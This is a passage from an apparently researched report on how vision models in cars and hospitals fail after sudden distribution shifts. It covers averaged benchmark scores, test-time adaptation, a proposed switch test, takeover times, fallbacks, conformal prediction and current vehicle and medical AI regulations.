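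Even when a test includes the shift, averaging the results can hide its effect. Suppose a model processes 10,000 images after a sudden shift and gets 45% of the first 500 right, then 80% of the other 9,500. Its mean accuracy is 78.25% (225 + 7,600 correct out of 10,000). At ten images a second, the model was wrong on more than half the images for the first 50 seconds, but its mean is less than two points below the 80% it reached afterward.

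With n early images in a stream of N,

mean accuracy = later accuracy − (n/N) × (later accuracy − early accuracy)

Early failures affect a model's overall score less as the test gets longer. The same model would score 62.5% on a stream of 1,000 images and 79.65% on one of 50,000, which is about the length of a full run on one ImageNet-C corruption. In a run that long, getting every image in the first batch of 64 wrong would lower a model's score by only about 0.1 percentage points.

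The mean can also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose a rival gets 70% of the first 500 images right and 78% of the rest. Its mean is 77.6%, so it ranks below the first model, although it makes 150 errors in those 500 images and the first model makes 275. The first model catches up in overall accuracy only after 6,750 images, or about 11 minutes, so the rival is more accurate in any shorter spell of fog.

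In the timing experiments by Sreeram and colleagues, TENT's average over a full run hid its slow start in the same way.

### How adaptation papers report their scores

Sreeram and colleagues describe the mean over the whole stream as the conventional score for test-time adaptation. Their own three scores improve on this by taking computing time into account, but each still combines results from the whole stream. The formulas start from the accuracy on each batch, so anyone who runs such a test already has a figure for the first batch and could publish it without a new experiment.

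A few recent papers report early accuracy in some form.

| Paper | What it reports about the time after a shift |
|---|---|
| *NEO* (2025) | Accuracy after adapting on one batch of 64 images |
| *Tempora* (2026), by Sreeram and colleagues | Average accuracy while a method uses up a limited computing budget |
| *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) | Number of batches until recovery, measured in a simulation with one adjustable parameter |
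| *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026) | Error at the moment of an abrupt switch and after 10, 20 and 40 labelled updates |

The last of these comes closest to measuring the window, since it gives the error before any update has taken effect. But it tests a method that receives labels, which aren't available to a car driving in fog.

A score for the first batch alone is statistically noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 45%, chance can move its score on 64 images by about 12 points either way. Pooling the first batches from all 15 ImageNet-C alterations gives 960 images and a margin of about 3 points. Researchers could narrow the margin further by running each stream several times, reshuffling the images each time.

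*Guess-and-Learn (G&L)* (2025) uses a format that would suit this purpose. It tests models that start with no labelled examples of a task and plots the running total of mistakes as each model learns. A similar curve that started at a sudden shift would rise steeply during the window and flatten as the model recovered. Its height at 20 seconds would be the number of mistakes a car had made by then, whatever happened later.

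### The model without its monitor and fallback

Most benchmarks count how many images the model gets right. In use, the danger also depends on the monitor and the fallback. Suppose two cars use the same model, which gets 45% of images right in fog. One car stops relying on the model after two seconds and the other after 20. The model's benchmark score is the same in both cases, but at ten images a second, the first car acts on about 11 wrong answers and the second on about 110.

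A test of the model alone can exaggerate the danger for a car with a quick and dependable fallback, and it can miss other dangers entirely. According to Waymo, its cars recognised the dark traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut, but remote staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for help. Perfect perception would not have prevented this failure. Testing one complete car would not have revealed it either, because it occurred only when many cars requested help at once.

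Some tests include a fallback but assume that it always works. Sreeram and colleagues make this criticism of a 2024 test by Alfarra and colleagues, in which a second model answers any batch that a slow adaptation method misses. The test assumes that running this second model costs nothing. Every batch gets a valid answer, so the score hides how often the adapting model was unavailable. In their own test for streams that do not wait, Sreeram and colleagues give no credit for a missed batch:

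score = share of batches answered × accuracy on those batches

A method that answers only half the batches must be twice as accurate as the frozen model to match its score. Engineers could score a monitor that switches the model off the same way, if they also counted what the fallback does while the model is off.

### Too few transitions

A car that records 500 images after entering a fog bank has gone through one transition. The images share the same fog, road and light, so they show how the model coped on that occasion and provide little evidence about the next fog bank. If a system gets through n independent transitions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as

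1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level. For large n this is about 3/n. Testers would need about 300 transitions without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.

SHIFT has 600 sequences in which conditions change, far more than a road test could easily collect. The sequences cover four kinds of change equally and come in three lengths.

| Length of sequence | Sequences per kind of change | Highest failure rate consistent with no failures |
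|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 125 | 2.4% |
| 200 seconds | 20 | 14% |
| 2,000 seconds | 5 | 45% |

Small groups cause the same trouble in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues tested ten copies of a skin-disease classifier and found that their accuracy on some skin types varied more than their overall accuracy. The test set had only 109 images of one of the darker skin types, so the researchers could not tell real differences between the copies from chance for that group, as they had expected. The copies might have given patients with that skin type very different results without the test revealing it.

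### The case for ordinary tests

These gaps matter less when ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift, and Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that it often does. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on ordinary and shifted images. Across 790 models tested on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy in artificial fog with an R² of 0.990, where 1 is a perfect fit. Across 162 models that classified satellite images, it predicted accuracy on later years' images from the worst-performing region with an R² of 0.984. The pattern held across different network designs, training times and amounts of data.

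To draw the line, Miller and colleagues convert each accuracy to a point on the normal curve with the function Φ⁻¹, which turns 50% into 0 and 97.5% into 1.96. The relationship is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

where a is the line's slope and b its height. Both depend on the shift. The table shows two invented shifts with a slope of 1.

| Ordinary accuracy | After a shift with b = −1 | After a shift with b = −2 |
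|---|---|---|
| 90% | 61% | 24% |
| 95% | 74% | 36% |

The correlation is perfect in both columns, and the better model stays ahead. But an ordinary test cannot show whether that model's accuracy will fall to 74% or 36%. To predict this, a developer needs to know b, and can estimate it only by testing models on labelled images from the same shift. Accuracy on the line can therefore help a developer choose between models, but it does not predict how badly the chosen model will do in an untested condition.

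Choosing a model by its accuracy on the ordinary test is not always safe either. In one exception reported by Miller and colleagues, the task was to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the ordinary test had anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% accuracy at a new hospital. Heavy augmentation reduced this spread but did not eliminate it.

### Equal scores before a shift, unequal scores after it

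A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 models, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The models' average accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points.

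On the most heavily pixelated photographs, the copies' average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of the copies fall between 15% and 25%. The copies hardly differed on brightened images, where the standard deviation was 0.3 points, so the seed matters more for some shifts than for others. A copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered images.

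The researchers repeated the experiment with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on JFT-300M, a huge image collection. The copies averaged 55.5% accuracy on the pixelated photographs, far above ResNet-50's average. But on images with altered contrast, the standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 1.9 points, about 20 times that on ordinary photographs.

These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from weak to strong, and a line through all of them can correctly predict that a model with 90% accuracy will do better in fog than one with 60%. The line is almost no help in choosing among 50 models that all score about 76%. A developer about to deploy a model usually faces this second choice, having already discarded the weak candidates.

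### Recent counterexamples

A positive trend over a whole test set can also hide a negative one in most of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Models that did better on the original collections generally did better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search for a subset of those X-rays on which this relationship was reversed. It found 55,000, or 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

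A model can do worse on 77% of the images and still score higher overall if it does much better on the other 23%. For example, a model that scores 2 points lower than another on the large group and 20 points higher on the small one is about 3 points ahead overall. In the experiment, models with better overall results did worse on patients with disease of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. If many such patients suddenly arrived at a hospital, the model it had picked as the best could therefore have the largest drop in performance.

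A search through thousands of images could turn up an odd group by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked the result on models they had not used in the search. The correlation stayed positive in random groups of images and was almost absent in the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The size of the group that shows the reversal depends on the data. In a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest such group was only 6% of the images.

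MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* states the finding more strongly, quoting one of the researchers as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6 to 75% of new data. The correlations support only the weaker claim that better models tended to do worse on those images. The program also needed labels from the new hospital to find those images.

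Mistakes in the training labels can reverse the trend too. In experiments on satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a negative correlation when the training set contained wrong labels and the models had learned to reproduce them. When training stopped earlier, the correlation stayed positive. This matters for hospitals because programs often extract X-ray labels from written reports and make mistakes.

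The choice of benchmarks may also make ordinary accuracy look more dependable than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks leave out the shifts in which a shortcut stops working. A shortcut is a feature, such as a hospital's marking on its X-rays, that correlates with a disease in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease itself. If researchers mostly test shifts that leave shortcuts intact, the models that best exploit them will keep scoring highest.

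Estimating accuracy from unlabelled images does not avoid this problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for doing this and found that they failed on datasets whose groups had strong misleading correlations of this kind, but worked much better on groups without such correlations.

Ordinary accuracy is still a sensible first filter, since a model that does badly in clear weather will rarely do well in fog. Models that pass it also need to be tested on the change itself.

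### A switch test

A switch test would run the complete system through a change at a known moment:

1. Testers run the model, monitor and fallback together in familiar conditions. If the model will adapt in use, it also adapts in the test.
2. They switch the conditions without notifying the system, at a different moment in each run.
3. They keep the images coming at the normal rate, without pausing for the monitor or an adaptation method to catch up.
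4. They record the time of every output, alarm, fallback and change to the model, and compare each output with its label.
5. They restore the original conditions and continue recording, because a model that has adapted to fog may then fail in clear weather.
6. They repeat the test many times and include runs without a switch, in which every alarm is false.

The main result would be a curve of error against time since the switch. The same records would give the detection delay, the time to fallback, the length of the window and the recovery period for any target error. A theory of recovery complexity predicts how some of these should vary, and the curve would show how a real model behaves. The estimated error at any instant would have a margin of up to 10 percentage points either way with 100 runs, and up to 5 with 400.

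Adaptation researchers already do part of this. In the usual set-up for continual adaptation, as Maharana and colleagues define it, nobody tells the model when conditions change or resets it afterwards. Those who build the test stream know where each change occurs, so they could publish the error for each batch around it.

SHIFT has more of what a switch test needs. Sun and colleagues made the dataset with CARLA, a driving simulator. Its 600 changing sequences go from day to night or from clear weather to rain, fog or overcast skies. The new condition reaches full strength halfway through each sequence, which then returns to its starting condition. Every frame is labeled, at ten frames a second.

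| Part of the test | What SHIFT provides |
|---|---|
| Change at a known moment | Yes, but it builds up over 10, 100 or 1,000 seconds |
| Error over time | Labels for every frame, and published curves for one adaptation method |
| Return to the original conditions | Yes, in every changing sequence |
| Detection delay | Not measured |
| Fallback | Not measured, and recorded images cannot respond to braking |

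The published curves come from TENT, which updated a segmentation network on every frame. It improved the network's score at night, but the score did not return to its original daytime level when daylight returned. Faster changes also required larger update steps to work best, so an engineer who tuned the method on a slow sunset could choose steps too small for a sudden fog bank. Sun and colleagues also measured calibration, which matters for any monitor that relies on confidence, but only in sequences with fixed conditions.

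Testers could create an abrupt switch by joining a clear sequence to a foggy one, but the street would change too, and a monitor might react to that. Joining pairs of clear sequences would show how often this happens. Running the driving system live in the simulator would be better, because the fog could appear on the same street and the car's braking would change what its camera records next.

### What a switch test would still miss

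The simulated change may differ from the real one. Sun and colleagues compared several networks on SHIFT and on BDD100K, a set of real driving scenes, and found that the methods ranked in the same order and lost accuracy in similar patterns. This supports using a simulator to choose between systems, but it does not establish that a three-second detection delay in simulated fog would also be three seconds on a real road, where water may collect on the lens.

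Hospitals cannot produce a new virus variant for a test, but they can replay old X-rays in the order they arrived, with laboratory results as labels, and run the model and monitor as if the dates were current. This could measure the model's error and the monitor's detection delay after a past change, but not how doctors would have responded to the alarm. The next variant may also affect the lungs differently.

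A driver who knows that a car test is under way is likely to watch the road more closely than one who has relied on the system for months, so the test would underestimate how long drivers normally need to take over.

The number of transitions in ordinary use is also unknown. A switch test measures the harm from each change, while the total depends on how often changes occur:

extra errors per year = sudden shifts per year × extra errors per shift

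If entering fog causes 70 extra errors, as in the earlier example, a car that enters fog ten times a year makes 700 extra errors, and one that enters it 200 times makes 14,000. Only records from the road can show how often cars enter fog, and they would have to include journeys on which nothing went wrong.

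## What are the safety consequences, and what limits them?

A sudden shift does the most harm when the model and its safeguards fail together. Cars or hospitals that run the same model make the same errors at the same time, people who trust it check it less, and a fallback designed for occasional use may receive hundreds of requests at once. Automatic braking and a different type of sensor can still help within seconds. Some safeguards let the model decline to answer or give a set of possible answers (a prediction set), but these rely on confidence scores that the shift may have distorted. Human review is too slow for a car. Current rules require makers to plan for such conditions but set almost no time limits for noticing a shift or correcting the model.

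### Errors shared by every copy

A carmaker usually installs a vision model with the same parameters in every car of a model line. If thick fog makes one car miss a parked van, the next car of that line will probably miss it too. Human drivers also do worse in fog, but they differ in eyesight, speed and caution, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla covers about 3.2 million vehicles that rely on cameras alone, so very many cars can share a single weakness.

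Shared errors between cars do not change the average number of accidents. If 1,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a foggy day, they average one crash per foggy day, whether or not their failures are independent. If the failures are independent, more than five cars will crash on fewer than one in 1,000 foggy days. If the cars always fail together, all 1,000 crash on an average of one foggy day in 1,000, and none crash on the rest.

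Shared errors also weaken backups. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog, and that 1% of pedestrians appear in fog. Each detector then misses 1.39% overall. An engineer who multiplied the two averages would expect both to miss the same pedestrian 0.019% of the time. But even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, the true figure is

0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.17%

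That is almost nine times as high, and 94% of the joint misses happen in fog. A backup can therefore perform very well on average but poorly in the conditions it is meant for.

Two models with the same training will often miss the same pedestrians. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 with different random seeds, and the copies classified an average of 19.7% of heavily pixelated photographs correctly. Two copies with that accuracy can together get at most 39.4% of the photographs right, so both are wrong on at least 60.6%. A copy trained with a new seed would therefore not be a useful backup for this shift.

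One advantage of identical copies is that a single correction can repair them all. The first car to enter a fog bank could also warn the cars behind it, if the fleet can share warnings.

### Reliance on a system that has worked so far

People learn how far to trust a system from its record. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the chance of failure on the next trip at 1/(n + 2) after n trips without one, or about 0.1% after 1,000 trips. If all 1,000 trips were in clear weather, the estimate does not apply to fog, but a driver may trust the system just as much there.

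A doctor can make the same mistake for good reasons. In the earlier X-ray example, 3% of the model's negative results were wrong before a wave of infections, and 25% were wrong once a new variant left more infected patients with clear lungs. A doctor who had stopped double-checking negative results would have been right to do so until the variant arrived.

Drivers who rely on automation need time to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Take-over time was measured from a takeover request or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how different circumstances changed take-over time.

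| Circumstance | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| No takeover request, compared with a request | +0.58 s |
| Looking at something else with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual one alone | −1.41 s |

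The figures for closed eyes, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. A driver whose car has never failed has had no practice taking over and may be holding a phone, so several of these effects are likely to slow the driver at once. They were measured in separate experiments, so they can't simply be added together. If the monitor also misses the fog, the driver gets no request to take over.

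### Fallbacks that receive every request at once

A fallback that relies on people or road space has limited capacity. Suppose a fleet of 500 robotaxis normally makes 60 requests for remote help an hour, and each takes one minute. Ten remote workers would be busy only a tenth of the time. If a power cut makes all 500 cars request help at once, the last car waits 50 minutes and the average wait is about 25. Even with twice the staff, the last car would wait 25 minutes.

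Waymo said this kind of overload stalled its cars in San Francisco. A fleet operator can reduce the risk by letting cars handle common problems without help, for example by treating a dark traffic signal as a stop sign. It can also limit the number of cars on the road to what its staff could support in an emergency, but that means fewer taxis on ordinary days.

Switching off a model can also overload the radiologists who take over its work. If the model normally clears 100 of a hospital's 200 daily X-rays without a radiologist, switching it off gives the radiologists another 100 to read each day. At three minutes per X-ray, that is five extra hours of work a day. The extra work would come during a wave of infections, when some of the radiologists might be ill.

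### Handing over at 30 metres a second

A car on a motorway may travel at 30 metres a second, or 108 km/h. If its monitor takes two seconds to detect fog and the driver needs another five to take over, the car covers 210 metres in that time and then needs more road to stop. The table compares this case with a car that starts to brake as soon as the alarm sounds. Both brake at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on a dry road.

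| Stage | Driver takes over | Car brakes on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the fog (2 s) | 60 m | 60 m |
| Waiting for the driver (5 s) | 150 m | 0 m |
| Braking to a stop (7.5 s) | 113 m | 113 m |
| Total | 323 m | 173 m |

The car that brakes by itself stops 37 metres before the point where the other car's driver would begin to respond. Neither responds fast enough to avoid an obstacle just inside the fog. If visibility is 100 metres, a car at this speed reaches a parked van 3.3 seconds after the van comes into view.

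Five seconds is longer than the average driver takes to resume control, but many drivers would need more. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles. Its fastest figures come from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle makers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were probably trained testers watching the road, so the figures suit an attentive driver better than one reading messages. According to earlier reviews cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and ten seconds is adequate. With a two-second detection delay added, those times correspond to 270 and 360 metres of travel.

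Takeover times also have a long tail of slow responses, which an average doesn't show. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all drivers take over within three seconds and that the natural logarithms of their times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A system that allows five seconds would then give 15% of drivers too little time. Allowing seven seconds would reduce that to 4.5%, and allowing ten would reduce it to 0.8%.

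A driver who has taken over is not necessarily in full control. Liang and colleagues count a takeover from the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. A driver can do this before understanding what is ahead. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that faster takeovers were associated with harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes, so a fast response does not guarantee a safe one. Its results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues on some points. It found slower responses to urgent requests, while they found faster ones, so the effect of urgency on response time is uncertain.

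Warning the driver much earlier can also be dangerous, because drivers could mistake the request for a false alarm and ignore it, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues.

### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down helps even if nobody knows what the model is missing. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres a second cuts a car's braking distance from 113 metres to 50 and its energy in a collision by 56%. With 100 metres of visibility, the driver or another sensor has 5 seconds to respond to a parked van instead of 3.3. The lower speed adds less than three minutes over 10 km of fog.

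The car still needs a signal to slow down, so a monitor that misses the fog provides no protection. False alarms also do more harm when they trigger the brakes. If 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and have one false alarm every 100 hours of driving, the fleet brakes needlessly 100 times a day, sometimes in front of a driver who does not expect it.

Stopping in a traffic lane has its own risks, so where the car stops matters as much as how soon. A camera model that fog has made unreliable may not be able to find a safe place. One solution is to choose possible stopping places in advance and store them on the car's map, so that the car does not have to look for one while the model is unreliable.

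### Different types of sensor

If the shift affects only the camera, a different type of sensor can work from the first second, without waiting for a monitor. Radar did far better than a camera in the fog tests described earlier. A second camera running a different model would help much less, because the same fog would affect its images.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car combines its output with the camera's. The detector YOLO11m missed 64% of people at night. Suppose radar misses 20% of the same people, and its misses are independent of the camera's. If the car brakes when either sensor detects a person, it misses 13%. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 71%, which is worse than using the camera alone.

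If a car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. Designers might prefer to require the sensors to agree, because in clear weather that rule prevents needless stops with little added risk, and then find that it fails in fog. A network that learns to combine the sensors from clear-weather data may also fail in fog, because it may learn to give the camera more weight. The system could change the rule when fog arrives, but that requires a monitor and brings back the detection delay.

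### Declining to answer

A model can decline to answer when its confidence is low and leave the decision to a person or another system. This suits a hospital, where a radiologist can read the film. If the model declines a quarter of 200 films a day, the radiologists have 50 more to read, which takes two and a half hours at three minutes each. A car's model can also decline to classify an object, but the car still has to steer and brake.

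Letting a model decline to make a prediction also fails when the model is confident but wrong. A chest X-ray model may assign high confidence to "no infection" when the lungs are clear, so it would not decline more often for a variant of the disease that leaves them clear. Frequent declining would also leave a car without its model's predictions for much of a journey, as in the earlier test on street scenes from India.

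### Prediction sets

A prediction set is a list of classes that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method behind it, conformal prediction, works with any classifier. In its standard form, developers do the following:

1. They take labelled images that the model has not trained on, called the calibration set, and calculate a score for each: R = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct class.
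2. They sort the scores. With 1,000 images and a 90% target, they take the 901st smallest as the threshold q.
3. In use, the set for a new image includes every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%. The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks, apart from ties. The chance that it is among the 901 lowest is therefore 901/1,001, or 90.01%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model will produce large sets.

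The argument fails after a sudden shift because the new images no longer come from the same source. In the earlier example, light fog lowers the probability of "pedestrian" to 27%, which keeps it in the set alongside "no pedestrian". In thick fog the probability falls to 5%, and the set contains only "no pedestrian". The planning software would then receive a single answer when the model's probabilities are most misleading.

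*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measures how far coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the correct class, falls on ImageNet-C. The researchers calibrated a ResNet-152 on 1,000 clean photographs for 90% coverage, then tested it on altered ones. Coverage was 87% under the mildest noise and 50% under the strongest, where the sets missed the correct class five times as often as the target allowed.

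The researchers also tested sets designed to allow for a shift. One version uses the threshold

q = quantile of R at level (1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)) + ρ), plus η

where δ is the permitted miss rate, K is the number of calibration images and β is the permitted chance that an unlucky calibration set breaks the guarantee. The shift enters through ρ, the share of images that may change in any way at all, and η, the most by which the scores of the others may rise. The next table shows results for the mildest motion blur, with δ and β at 0.1, ρ at 0.02 and η at 0.002.

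| Type of set | Coverage | Median number of classes | Trials in which every set held all 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.4% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Allows for shift, guarantee holds on average over calibration sets | 90.7% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Allows for shift, by the formula above | 96.0% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Allows for shift, with a further fixed margin | 96.7% | 10.7 | 34% |

The researchers chose ρ and η so that the second type would meet its target at the mildest level. A developer preparing for an unknown shift could not choose them this way. The formula can also allow for only a limited amount of shift. With 1,000 calibration images, the quantile level starts at 0.934 before any allowance for shift, so a ρ above about 0.065 pushes it past the largest score, and the set becomes useless because it contains all 1,000 classes. Fog changes every image, and η can cover this only if the model's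 scores change very little.

Newer networks lose less coverage. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) reports tests on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of familiar objects. One method of building prediction sets gave 87% coverage for DINOv2 and 76% for VICReg, another pretrained network. A more cautious method raised DINOv2's coverage to 91% but increased its average set size from 1.3 to 7.5 classes. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) found that vision transformers with a suitable method often stayed within a few percentage points of the target coverage under moderate corruption. For ResNet-50 with the simplest method, even the smallest corruptions broke the coverage guarantee.

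In medicine, a change in the share of infected patients can break the 90% coverage guarantee even if each patient's X-ray looks the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrates this by resampling a test set to change its mix of classes. The guarantee breaks because the 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose the prediction sets include the correct answer for 92% of healthy patients and 52% of infected ones. Coverage is 90% when 5% of patients are infected, but falls to 77% when 37% are. Developers can calibrate each class separately to avoid this, but they need enough labelled examples of every class.

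Recalibrating with labelled images from the new conditions restores the coverage guarantee. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) showed that prediction sets kept their coverage on a new collection of photographs if the calibration images came from that collection. A hospital with 200 laboratory results a day could collect 1,000 labels in five days, but one that labels ten films a day would need 100 days. A method in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reduces the loss of coverage by using unlabelled images from the new conditions to give more weight to the calibration images that resemble them. Like test-time adaptation, it first needs enough new images.

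### Leaving early on a forecast

A system can avoid operating unadapted after a shift by stopping before the shift arrives. Waymo did this when it paused its San Francisco service before storms. This safeguard interrupts service and depends on an accurate forecast.

Suppose a city has 20 days of flooding a year, and forecasts predict 80% of them, but half of all flood warnings are false. That makes 32 warnings a year, 16 of them false. An operator that stops on every warning loses 16 days of service to false warnings, about 4% of the year, and still gets no warning on four flood days. Stopping only in flood-prone districts would reduce the loss, if the operator knows which districts those are.

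Some shifts, such as power cuts, come without warning, but others are easier to predict than floods. A car can calculate where low sun could cause glare, because the sun's position and the road's direction are known in advance, although clouds may prevent the glare. Hospitals often hear of a new variant spreading elsewhere weeks before it reaches their own patients, so they have time to arrange more human review.

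### Human review in hospitals

A radiologist who reads every film can catch the model's errors from the first day of a shift, before any monitor has raised an alarm. Reading 200 films a day at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. A hospital that bought the model to save that time loses most of the benefit.

Reviewing only some of the films leaves gaps. If radiologists check only the films the model flags, they miss its false negatives, which the new variant in the earlier example made more common. Checking ten random films a day can reveal every kind of error, but radiologists may need weeks to notice a drop of 5 points.

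Review also helps less if the radiologist has come to rely on the model. In the earlier example, the model missed 185 infected patients per 1,000 after the variant arrived. A radiologist who judged the films independently and recognised 70% of those patients would still miss 56, while one who was inclined to agree with the model and recognised only 30% would miss 130. These percentages are invented, but they show why it matters whether the radiologist records an opinion before seeing the model's answer. No radiologist can recognise an infection that has left no trace on the film, so a laboratory test is the better safeguard for those patients.

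### What vehicle rules require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design cannot handle the conditions. A camera model failing in fog is a typical example. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk from those they know about, and test for others. The standard describes a process and leaves developers to justify the remaining risk, so it sets no general limit on how long a car may take to detect fog. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

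UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must start a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre at once. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h, according to the text on MarkLines, an automotive information site. At that speed, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which the car travels 361 metres in the same time. The regulation also requires manufacturers to have a strategy, such as reducing speed, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range, but it doesn't specify how quickly the system must detect those conditions.

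UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, covers driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible throughout. The United States does not take part in the agreement behind these regulations, so neither regulation applied to the Tesla crashes.

A broader regulation for automated driving, No. 185, was still a draft in late 2026. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations notified member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026), and unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The draft requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*,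 2026). Such a driver slows down in fog, but the comparison does not set a fixed detection time.

The draft United Nations rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented safety argument and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). The rules can therefore cover hazards that no test includes, but they also depend on how well the manufacturer and the authorities judge the evidence.

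According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the draft specifies when a car must fall back to a safer state, usually a stop, but not how it should get there or what the final state should be. SAE, an association of vehicle engineers, argues in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) that a car leaving its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe place. But it points out in *ADS* (2026) that makers do not have to report a successful stop that leaves the car in an unsafe place. A fleet could therefore block intersections with little of it appearing in the required reports, as long as each car stopped as designed.

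Regulators are discussing these gaps, but none of the following proposals is law. Papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include a proposal that a car with too little time to hand over control should go straight to its fallback. A British paper suggests considering requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive, as happened in San Francisco. The Netherlands proposes that makers manage AI through organisational processes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This could shorten the window before a model adapts.

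China has its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026. If a driver fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, including remote assistance, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

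### What medical and general AI rules require

Under FDA guidance, a medical device maker's predetermined change control plan (described earlier) should include a protocol for developing, testing and installing the planned changes, and an assessment of their risks. US law also allows the FDA to require notification if a device does not work as intended under its plan.

Such a plan can let a maker update a model without waiting for a new FDA submission, but it sets no deadline for updates. A maker with an approved plan still has to notice the shift, collect labels and test the new version. A variant may also require a change the plan does not cover, such as a new definition of the condition the model detects, and the maker would then need a new submission.

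Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Under Article 14, makers must help the people who oversee a system stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article sets a time limit for detecting a shift or for how long a system may stay unreliable.

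These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including many medical devices. The Act leaves cars to vehicle law, and the EU must only consider the Act's requirements when it writes new vehicle rules.
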